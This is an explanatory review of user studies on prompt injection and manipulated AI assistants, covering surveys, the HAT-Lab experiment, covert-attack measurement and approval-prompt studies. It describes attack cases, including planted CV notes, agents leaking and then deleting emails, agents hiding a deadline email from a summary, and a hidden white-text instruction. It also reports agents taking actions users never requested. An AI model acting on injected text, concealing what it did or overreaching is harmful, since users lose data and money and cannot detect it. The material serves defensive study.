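Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. The sample was chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 35.7% used an assistant such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and the researchers analysed detailed answers from 906 of these weekly users. In that group, 601 people used assistants at work and 763 in their free time, and many did both.

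| Habit | At work | In free time | What it exposes the user to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading content that somebody else made | 39.3% | 34.9% | Indirect prompt injection hidden in the content |
| Connecting the assistant to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% | Data theft or unwanted actions through that program, if an injection succeeds |
| Both of these | 12.0% | 8.3% | Planted text that arrives in a file and acts through the connected program |
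| Never editing prompts for privacy | 18.8% | 25.8% | Theft of private details from the conversation or the assistant's memory |

Grosse and Ebert consider the combination in the third row the most dangerous. Their example is an employee who uploads a PDF received from outside the company to an assistant connected to email or a calendar. If the survey's shares hold for the whole population, about 3% of UK adults combined the two habits at work. But the question covered any content the user hadn't made, including a colleague's meeting notes, and most of it was presumably harmless.

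The combined figure also leaves out some people who were exposed. At work, 6.3% had connected their email to an assistant, and 5.8% had done so in their free time. Even if the user uploads nothing, planted text can reach these assistants by email, and an assistant that searches the web reads text written by strangers. The survey also missed people who use AI without realising it, for instance inside a search engine.

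Grosse and Ebert didn't ask whether people let an assistant run code, which could allow an injection to delete files or install software. The nearest figure is the 4.2% who had connected a program for writing code in their free time. About a quarter of the whole sample had tried to get an assistant to produce something it had refused. This is jailbreaking rather than injection, but someone who copies a jailbreak prompt from the internet could get one written by an attacker. The survey doesn't show how many people got their prompts that way.

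These answers date from June and July 2024, a year before Brave reported the flaw in Comet. More people probably connect an assistant to their accounts now that AI browsers are available.

Grosse and Ebert tested whether several characteristics predicted the risky habits, including people's ratings of their own skill with technology and chatbots and their concern about security. None of these predicted who loaded other people's content at work, and the only significant predictor of connecting programs at work was whether the employer allowed AI assistants. This suggests that general confidence or worry isn't enough to change these habits. It doesn't show that teaching is useless, because people can be good with computers and still know nothing about prompt injection.

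### Passwords and other secrets

More than 92% of the people who used assistants at work said they never shared passwords, bank details or passport numbers with them. The true figure may be lower, since some people won't admit to being careless and others won't notice that they were. Grosse and Ebert give the example of a person who asks for advice about their depression without considering this sensitive information.

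People seem less careful with information from work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports on a 2025 survey in which 43% said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools. The company CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, ran the survey. The 43% figure is consistent with the UK result, because sensitive work information covers far more than passwords.

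Keeping passwords out of the conversation is sensible, but it would not have stopped the attacks researchers have demonstrated on AI browsers, because the user's safety depended on what the agent could access. Comet found the login code in the user's Gmail, and Atlas could read a password typed into a web page.

Users can limit this access, or clear an assistant's memory, only if they know which settings exist. The UK survey suggests that many don't. Only 14.1% knew that they could stop an assistant's maker from using their conversations to train its models, and 76.5% weren't sure. This is a privacy setting rather than a defence against injection, but it is one of the better-known settings AI companies offer.

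### Whether people expect manipulation

The Federal Office for Information Security and the police crime prevention programme commissioned the German survey in 2026, and more than 3,000 people took part. According to heise online's *AI fraud*, 38% thought it realistic that somebody could manipulate an AI agent into disclosing personal data. Only a minority knew that invisible instructions in a document can mislead an AI system summarising it.

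Both questions describe indirect prompt injection without naming it, which makes them a better test than asking about the term. But describing an attack also gives people the idea. Some of the 38% may have agreed because AI seems risky in general, and might never have thought of the attack themselves.

Prompt injection is easier to understand if you know that an assistant receives instructions from people other than its user. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) asked 109 users whether they knew about system prompts. Of these, 43.1% knew, 45% had suspected something similar and 11.9% had no idea. The sample was small, and 44% of it used AI at least daily, so the general public probably knows less. Even users who know that developers give an assistant hidden instructions may not realise that strangers can do so too.

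In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) instead let people come up with the dangers themselves. In August 2025 they surveyed 960 people in the US, also through Prolific. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes. About half the participants read only the setup and had to say what could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong, in this example a recipe containing nuts, and had to describe a possible consequence.

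When people had to think of a problem themselves, 27.8% described poor or unsatisfactory answers and 26.7% described hallucination, in which the AI states something false as fact. Few mentioned malicious use, which in this study meant somebody using AI to harm others, such as a journalist generating a false report of a train accident. Even those few weren't necessarily thinking of an outsider tampering with the user's own assistant.

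The scenarios gave participants little reason to mention such tampering, so the results don't show that people are unaware of it. Li and colleagues left out the category closest to prompt injection, a model that misbehaves because of adversarial prompting, because they considered it to overlap with others. Waso produced only text and images, and no scenario had it sorting a user's email or shopping online. The researchers also acknowledge that participants mostly imagined themselves as the user, which may have made them less likely to think of malicious use.

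The scenario strongly affected the answers. When asked about AI's impact in general, people who saw a downside mostly mentioned effects on society, such as lost jobs, or on the environment. They also thought of injuries, legal trouble and lost money when given a scenario. If Waso had been reading their inbox in the scenario, they might have thought of a stranger's email as a risk. The difference also suggests that a lesson built around a familiar task would work better than a general warning about AI, though the study didn't test any lessons.

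The participants were unusually familiar with AI. Of them, 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Li and colleagues suspect that their advert, which mentioned generative AI, attracted people already interested in it. They also cite earlier research showing that Prolific's members know more about technology than the general public, a concern that also applies to the UK survey. Both surveys probably make the public look better informed than it is.

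The US survey contained a prompt injection. To catch participants who let a chatbot write their answers, the researchers ended each open question with an instruction, in small white text, to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that doesn't exist. Anyone who copied the question into a chatbot would have copied the instruction too, and the researchers could reject any answer containing the word. A criminal could use the same trick on people who paste text from a web page into an assistant.

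### Whom people hold responsible

Li and colleagues also asked who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI. People answered in their own words and could name more than one group, and 29.5% thought several groups should share the work. Governments and regulators came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, users in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. Meta, which develops AI models, helped fund the study, but these answers hardly favour AI companies.

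The question was about AI in general, and people might divide the responsibility differently for prompt injection. Those who mentioned users mostly wanted them to check the AI's answers and consider whether the AI suits the task. This is reasonable advice against hallucination, but it helps much less against a prompt injection that succeeds without the user noticing.

Some participants also thought users would need help to do their part. One wanted everyone who uses AI to receive "a disclosure about the harms that AI could cause", and several thought schools or universities should teach the subject.

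### Training at work

In CybSafe's *The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), 52% of employed participants said they had received no training on the security or privacy risks of AI tools. The survey, which also produced the figure on sensitive work information, covered more than 6,500 people in seven countries, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance. CybSafe sells products meant to improve how staff behave online, so it benefits commercially if training appears lacking.

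Some accounts, such as ASIS International's, give a figure of 58%. It comes from the same survey but refers to AI users rather than employed people, so the two numbers don't show that the situation got worse.

Neither figure shows what the training covered. An employee taught only to keep customer data out of ChatGPT would count as trained, even if nobody had told them that a document can contain instructions for the assistant. The share of employees who have learned about prompt injection must be smaller than the 48% who didn't report a lack of training, and could be much smaller. Testing whether such lessons change what people do requires trials rather than surveys.

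### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Awareness of phishing gives some idea of how widely the public understands online threats. In spring 2026, the German digital industry association Bitkom commissioned a survey of 1,005 people by telephone, which avoids recruiting mainly people who already spend a lot of time online. In Bitkom's *Von Malware bis Passkey* (2026), 43% said they knew what phishing was and another 34% had only heard of it. For malware (harmful software), the figures were 35% and 33%. These answers were self-reported, so fewer people may have been able to explain the terms correctly. Prompt injection is newer and harder to explain, so probably fewer people know what it is.

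Felix Kuhlenkamp, Bitkom's head of security, warns that knowing a term doesn't automatically lead people to act safely. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025*, which compares five years of its surveys, may contain an example. Awareness of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, rose from 52% to 77%, but regular use fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025.

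The fall may look worse than it was. The number of people who use a protection can't exceed the number who know about it, so the 94% presumably refers only to those who already knew. As awareness spread, people less interested in security would have joined that group, and its average use could have dropped without anyone giving up the habit. Even so, nearly half of the group weren't using the protection regularly in 2025.

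Other habits also weakened over the five years. The share of people who always check messages for signs of phishing fell from 51% to 36%, although people remained about as confident that they could spot a scam. The share who always install software updates immediately fell from 44% to 31%. People who delay updates miss fixes such as those for the extension flaws in Chrome and Edge, unless the software updates itself.

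## Experiments on whether people notice a manipulated assistant

In experiments with manipulated AI assistants, most people noticed nothing wrong, and few could say what had happened. Warnings helped, but people who saw the strongest warning still missed three in four attacks. These experiments are better evidence of how well users can protect themselves than surveys are, because the participants used an assistant instead of describing how they use one.

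Detection rates may be low because people overlook visible signs of manipulation, which teaching might help them notice. They may also be low because the attack leaves no sign in anything the user sees, so even a perfectly attentive person would miss it.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed of these experiments. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who surveyed Americans about the risks of AI.) The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) and paid 303 people from Prolific to do tasks there with the help of AI agents. Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the work, so that they wouldn't treat it as a security test.

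Five of the tasks contained an indirect prompt injection. For example, a hidden note in a CV improved one candidate's ranking, and a tampered questionnaire made a medical agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed. In the other four, the problem was in the agent's memory or tools. An email agent sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the messages. A travel agent added $10 to the price of one ride service to make its rival look cheaper. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attacks had worked 98.9% of the time in earlier tests, so nearly everyone was using a manipulated agent.

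The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing a risk. As a stricter measure, they checked whether people could correctly describe the attack.

Every participant also received one of three warnings. Some saw a single notice at the start, and others saw a small reminder beside every answer. The rest were interrupted by an alert when the agent produced something suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

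| Warning | Attacks noticed by all participants | By people with advanced technical expertise | By everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Even fewer people described the attack correctly, 2.7% with the one-time notice and 17.2% with the alert. The notice had little chance of working because only 24% of the people who got it reported seeing it.

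The alert helped more on some tasks than on others. When an agent wrote cover letters, the sign of tampering was the German spelling "Universität" in an English letter. People noticed something odd in 6.3% of cases with the notice and 40% with the alert. When a search agent invented its sources, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50%. But it rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the inflated fare and from 9.3% to 15% for the email theft. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. An alert can make people recheck an answer, but they still need something to compare it with, and few would know what the other ride should have cost.

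The experiment probably overstates how well the alert would work in a real product. The alert appeared when the output was suspicious, but a real product would have to recognise suspicious output by itself. If it could do that reliably, it might as well block the action.

### Technical experts and confident users

People with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than everyone else under all three warnings, even in tasks close to their own work. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. When a planted comment made an agent misjudge the quality of some code, 9.1% of the experts and 13.5% of the others noticed.

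Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work but assume the agent is working honestly. One participant trusted the AI "to get the logic right" and checked only for simple syntax errors. However, the gaps in the table are only three or four percentage points, and the researchers give no significance test for them, so it's safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't help than that it did harm.

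Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tampered with ChatGPT so that it wrote code with security flaws, then gave it to people with experience in programming and cybersecurity. The flaws went unnoticed by 7 of 8 participants with one method of tampering and by 10 of 13 with another. The groups were very small, and the study had no beginners for comparison. But the flaws were in the code itself, and these participants should have been better than most people at checking it. Even after taking part, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered such an attack.

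Confidence also did not predict whether people noticed attacks. In HAT-Lab, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI's output. The more confident people noticed 8.0% of attacks and the less confident 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they didn't. In Grosse and Ebert's UK survey, self-rated skill also did not predict risky habits at work.

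People who had little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those with more trust. The researchers see this as evidence for a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. But participants rated their trust in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed anything, so spotting something wrong, such as a strange word in a letter, may have led them to report less trust.

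A better clue comes from asking participants, before the tasks, whether they had heard of or experienced problems with AI systems. Those who had, or weren't sure, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't. Knowing that AI makes mistakes may therefore help a little, but the first group still missed about nine in ten attacks.

### Warnings that increased trust

Warnings sometimes reassured people instead of making them more cautious. In the reminder and alert groups, participants who missed the attack often said they trusted AI more after the experiment than before. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

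The alert group's pleasantness ratings fit this explanation. Those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, while those who noticed rated it 3.96. So a warning that fails to make someone check the output could leave them worse protected the next time. But the participants had also just finished several tasks with an agent that seemed to work well, which could raise anyone's trust.

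A group with no warning would have helped to separate these explanations, but HAT-Lab didn't have one. The 8.6% detection rate is therefore not a true baseline, though it may be close to one, given how few people saw the notice. Participants also did no tasks with an untampered agent, so the results can't show how often they would have called a normal answer questionable. An alert might make people more inclined to tick "unsure", but this can't be the whole effect, because correct descriptions also became more common.

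A more serious problem is that the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. According to its text, the researchers randomly assigned 101 people to the notice, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert. According to its tables, the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. The sizes in the tables would produce the paper's overall detection rate of 14.1%, whereas those in the text would give about 18%. If the tables are right, the groups weren't balanced as the researchers say, which raises doubts about the random assignment. The difference between the reminder and the alert would be nine tasks out of 180 in each group, too few to show that interrupting people works better. The results for single tasks, such as the 40% for the cover letter, would be based on about 20 people each.

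Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge, and conclude that teaching users about risks isn't enough to protect them. Participants rated the false depression score as the most serious attack, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But in the cover-letter questionnaire, participants read an explanation of what the attacker had done before they rated its severity. If the other questionnaires did the same, the ratings don't measure what people knew while they were working. The experiment also didn't test teaching, since nobody had a lesson beforehand.

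The researchers are more hopeful about letting people experience an attack. In the reminder and alert groups, over 90% of those who noticed one said they would be more careful in future. They stated this intention minutes after the event, so only a later test could show whether practice with simulated attacks changes what people do.

### Ready-made prompts with a few words changed

Participants in HAT-Lab had a chance of finding something odd, but in another experiment the manipulation changed just a few words of a prompt, which still made sense. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) studied people using prompts written by somebody else, such as those a chatbot suggests or a website collects. It found that replacing words with synonyms, such as "superior" for "ultimate", could make a model mention a chosen brand more often. The altered prompt contained no hidden instruction,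 so this is prompt manipulation without prompt injection.

The researchers recruited 845 people in the US and asked them to imagine shopping with a chatbot's help. Each person saw one suggested prompt, either the original or the altered version, and one answer to it. The prompts covered televisions, internet providers, parcel delivery, games consoles, investment platforms and laptops.

Participants answered eight questions about the prompt and the answer, including how clear they were, whether the prompt seemed biased and whether anything stood out. This gave 48 comparisons between the original and altered versions. In 42 of them, the two versions were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than a set margin. People preferred the altered version in three of the other six, and two were inconclusive. The altered version did worse in one, where people found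 the prompt about games consoles less clear.

Yet the changed words affected whether people noticed and chose the target brand. In five of the six categories, people who got the altered version were more likely to notice the brand, and in four they were more likely to choose it. For televisions, the share who chose it rose from 25.0% to 57.1%. Only laptops showed no significant effect on any measure.

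These figures come from prompts the researchers selected for working especially well. Across all the prompts they tested, mentions of a brand rose by an average of only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The models were also small, open ones from 2024, and nobody spent real money. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such prompts would have a large effect on shoppers today, but much better evidence that people can't recognise such a prompt by reading it.

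More careful reading wouldn't have solved this, because a user sees only one prompt and one answer and can't know what a slightly different prompt would have produced. Lin and colleagues compare the danger to running code copied from an untrusted source and recommend warning users against using strangers' prompts. Such a warning would have to focus on a prompt's source, because users can't detect the manipulation from the prompt's wording.

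### Chatbots that ask for personal details

The manipulation can also be in the assistant's standing instructions. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) set up chatbots to collect personal details from their users. An attacker could do this without breaking into any system, because services such as OpenAI's GPT Store let people publish chatbots with their own instructions.

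The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, made by combining four sets of instructions with three open models. One set produced an ordinary chatbot. In the other three, the chatbot was instructed to ask for personal details bluntly, after giving a useful answer, or in an empathetic way. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. They learned its real purpose at the end and could then withdraw their data.

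All three malicious versions obtained more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of their users disclosed something, compared with 24% of people given a voluntary form instead. The most common details were fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country, but some people also revealed health conditions or their income.

The blunt chatbot and the one that gave a useful answer first collected the most information, but they also aroused suspicion. People felt that these two asked for too much and were more likely to say they had given them false information. The researchers could confirm that 40 people had given false answers, often by checking the answers against Prolific's records. Of these people, 33 had used one of these two chatbots, 4 the empathetic version and 3 the ordinary chatbot.

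The empathetic version got less information than the other two malicious versions, but people trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false details. All three malicious versions asked for personal details about equally often, so people were reacting mostly to how the chatbot asked.

This result is more encouraging for education than the synonym experiment, because people could see the request on the screen. Those who found it suspicious could also protect themselves simply by lying. Many participants lacked a way to judge a request made in a friendly tone. A user could learn to ask whether the task needs the information, however pleasant the conversation, though Zhan and colleagues didn't test such a lesson.

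### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Users can also watch an AI agent work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how well people supervise an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that trick visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked box and an extra item in the shopping basket. These designs can also make an agent act against its user, though they are not prompt injections.

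The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people visited eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight, with some doing the supervised tasks first. In those tasks, they watched a recording of the agent. They could let it play to approve its actions, or skip the task if they objected.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising in 10 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The largest gain was for boxes ticked in advance, which 33.3% of people avoided when working alone and 80.0% when supervising. For a site that pushed visitors into registering, the rate fell from 40.0% to 25.0%. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could produce a drop of that size.

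Part of the improvement may be due to Operator rather than the people watching it. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator worked without a supervisor, avoiding the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopping to ask the user in the other five. In those five tasks, participants supervising Operator avoided the dark pattern only 25% to 82% of the time, compared with more than 90% in each of the other 11. If the recordings showed Operator behaving as it had before, participants did worst when it left the decision to them, which is also when an approval prompt would appear.

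Supervisors were also slightly less aware of the deception. After supervising, 66% said they had noticed no deception, compared with 59% after working alone. Several had looked only at the product or tab the agent chose. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent was doing something, which took attention away from the website.

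People nevertheless avoided some tricks they hadn't recognised, because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is useful for designing lessons, because noticing that an agent has left the task may be easier than identifying the trick behind it, and can be enough to prevent the harm. But the participants had nothing to do except watch the agent, which is rarely true in everyday use.

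### When the answer contains no trace

An attentive user can catch an attack in the assistant's answer only if the answer mentions it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, therefore divide the attack success rate into a covert and an overt part, according to whether the final answer shows any trace of the attack:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

Suppose a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and an instruction hidden in a transaction makes the agent change the user's password. In an overt success, the agent gives the total and mentions the new password. In a covert success, it gives only the total, which may well be correct.

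The share of successful attacks that are covert, meaning that the assistant's answer does not reveal them, varies widely. Lee and colleagues ran existing attacks on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, in a simulated bank, office, travel service and messaging program. One attack on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 41.8% of runs and succeeded covertly in 34.7% of all runs, so about five in six successful attacks were covert. A different attack on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 32.1% of runs but covertly in only 2.6%, so fewer than one in ten successful attacks were covert.

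A defence that stops most attacks may leave mainly covert ones. In tests on another model, Qwen3-235B, a defence that checks each action against the user's request reduced one attack's success rate from 37.6% to 11.1%. Nearly all the remaining successful attacks, 10.1% of runs, were covert. Users of the protected system would face far fewer successful attacks, but they would have even less chance of catching the rest by reading the answer.

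Users might miss an attack that was counted as an overt success. In this research, a model read the answers and decided whether they revealed anything. Most HAT-Lab participants overlooked the oddities in front of them, and a real user might likewise skim the answer or assume that the extra action was part of the job. The overt success rate is therefore an upper limit on how often users could catch an attack from the answer alone. However, the tests covered only one request at a time, and a user might discover a covert attack later in the conversation.

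The best evidence on hidden attacks against more recent models comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

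In 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also passed a check, which included whether it hid the attack. In one scenario, a user asks an agent about urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. The user relied on the agent to go through the inbox, and would have to go through it themselves to find out.

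| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions where the answer also passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable to attacks and Claude Opus 4.5 the least. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios included in the results by model, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Most scenarios required the attack to be concealed, so these rates are lower than ordinary attack success rates would be. Opus 4.5 took harmful actions more than 0.5% of the time, but in about three-quarters of those cases its answer failed the concealment check, so an attentive user might have noticed a clue in it.

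Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on how often attacks succeed in everyday use. The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Newer models can be much harder to attack. When the researchers repeated 2,679 successful attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

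### Signs a user could learn

Teaching is most likely to work for signs that people can check in a few seconds. The clearest examples in HAT-Lab were a foreign spelling in a letter and invented sources. A user who opens the sources behind an important claim will catch some manipulated answers and some hallucinations, without having to tell them apart. Few HAT-Lab participants could describe the attack correctly, but they wouldn't need to in order to discard a bad letter.

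Users can also treat a request for personal details as a sign of manipulation, if they judge it by what the task requires and not by how friendly the chatbot seems. Any action the user didn't ask for is another sign, whether the agent mentions it in the answer or performs it on the screen. If an agent that should be summarising a page opens the user's email, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration, the user can stop it without understanding why it happened.

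When an attack succeeds covertly, any remaining traces are outside the assistant's answer, for example in the sent folder. Even those can disappear, as when HAT-Lab's email agent deleted its messages. Most agents also show a history of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complicated for people to check effectively. A user could still look through the history after a task that involved money or private files.

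Other attacks give the user almost no sign of manipulation. A prompt with a few words replaced by synonyms looks normal, and so does the answer. An employer who receives a manipulated ranking of job candidates would have to reread the CVs to discover the manipulation. A summary that omits an email gives no hint that the email exists. Lessons in reading answers more carefully would help little against these attacks. Teaching could still influence what people do beforehand, such as where they get their prompts, which accounts they connect and which decisions they leave to an agent.

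## Experiments and usage data on asking users for approval

An approval prompt gives the user a last chance to stop an agent before it acts. In the largest experiment described here, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In a smaller one, people without a software background refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Part of the gap probably comes from how rarely bad requests appeared, but the prompts' wording and the participants' role also seem to matter.

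### What a user has to know to answer well

An approval prompt doesn't always show the information a user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. To know they should refuse, the user would have to remember the original restriction and know what the agent had put in the file several steps earlier, and an ordinary prompt shows neither of these.

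Other bad requests are visible in the approval prompt, such as a payment to a stranger or a command that deletes a home folder. To catch one, the user has to read the request, understand what it would do and compare that with the task. Anthropic tested this kind of request, which should be easier to catch.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic switched most customers to automated review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the study it used to justify the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command,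 which would not run even if approved, and recorded the tester's answer.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that automated review missed. If they had given the same answers as a second check after automated review, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

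People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while automated review stayed at the same level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop could also come from which testers were still answering, because those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

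The study has other limits. Anthropic was defending a product change. Its article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about damaging it. On the other hand, the vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the command presumably had little to do with the task, which should have made it easier to spot than an attack disguised as part of the work.

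The commands didn't come from injections either. But a user would see the same approval prompt if an injection led the agent to propose the same command, so the result is still some evidence of how people would respond. An attacker could also choose a command that looks harmless, and people would probably catch even fewer of those.

Anthropic had earlier been more cautious about automated review. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company wrote that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In a blog post about the later study, Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

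### What users approve in practice

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. The experiment is much better evidence that people miss dangerous requests, because the vendor knew which requests they should have refused.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may want the work done differently. Still, they show that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so users can judge it without working out what a command does.

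Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder reported, from earlier Anthropic data, that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Teaching users to read prompts would not help them in sessions where no prompts appear.

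Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

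### Eighteen requests in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like an assistant's ordinary users. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreaching, meaning the user hadn't asked for them. As in Anthropic's study, no attacker was involved.

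One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Method | People | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreaching | Overreaching actions blocked |
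|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 39% | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 70% | 53.9% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 52% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but results were similar in the original random sample.

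Yan's figure for automated review mostly measures users' answers. Claude Code's automated review blocks risky actions, whereas Yan's model handled eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, and users approved nearly half of those seven. If the model had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the airport ride.

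The rules did poorly because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, they were asked to approve 199 overreaching actions, and they approved 133. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without a prompt, but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would not have blocked any required actions, because every action of that kind was overreaching, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

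Before the task, participants answered questions about whether an assistant should ever take certain actions. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" was later asked to approve a matching action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more than the others. Those who chose "never" didn't see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with, but this can explain only part of the difference. In the rules group, 31 of the 35 people were prompted about the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps having written the rules reassured people, much as warnings reassured some participants in HAT-Lab, but Yan didn't test this. Participants felt about equally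 in control under all three methods.

### Why the refusal rates differ so much

People who were asked to approve every action in Yan's study refused bad requests more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers. They also approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing everything. Technical skill can't explain the difference, since Yan excluded people who worked in software. The seriousness of the actions can't explain it either, because an unwanted lounge pass in Yan's study is much less harmful than a dangerous command in Anthropic's.

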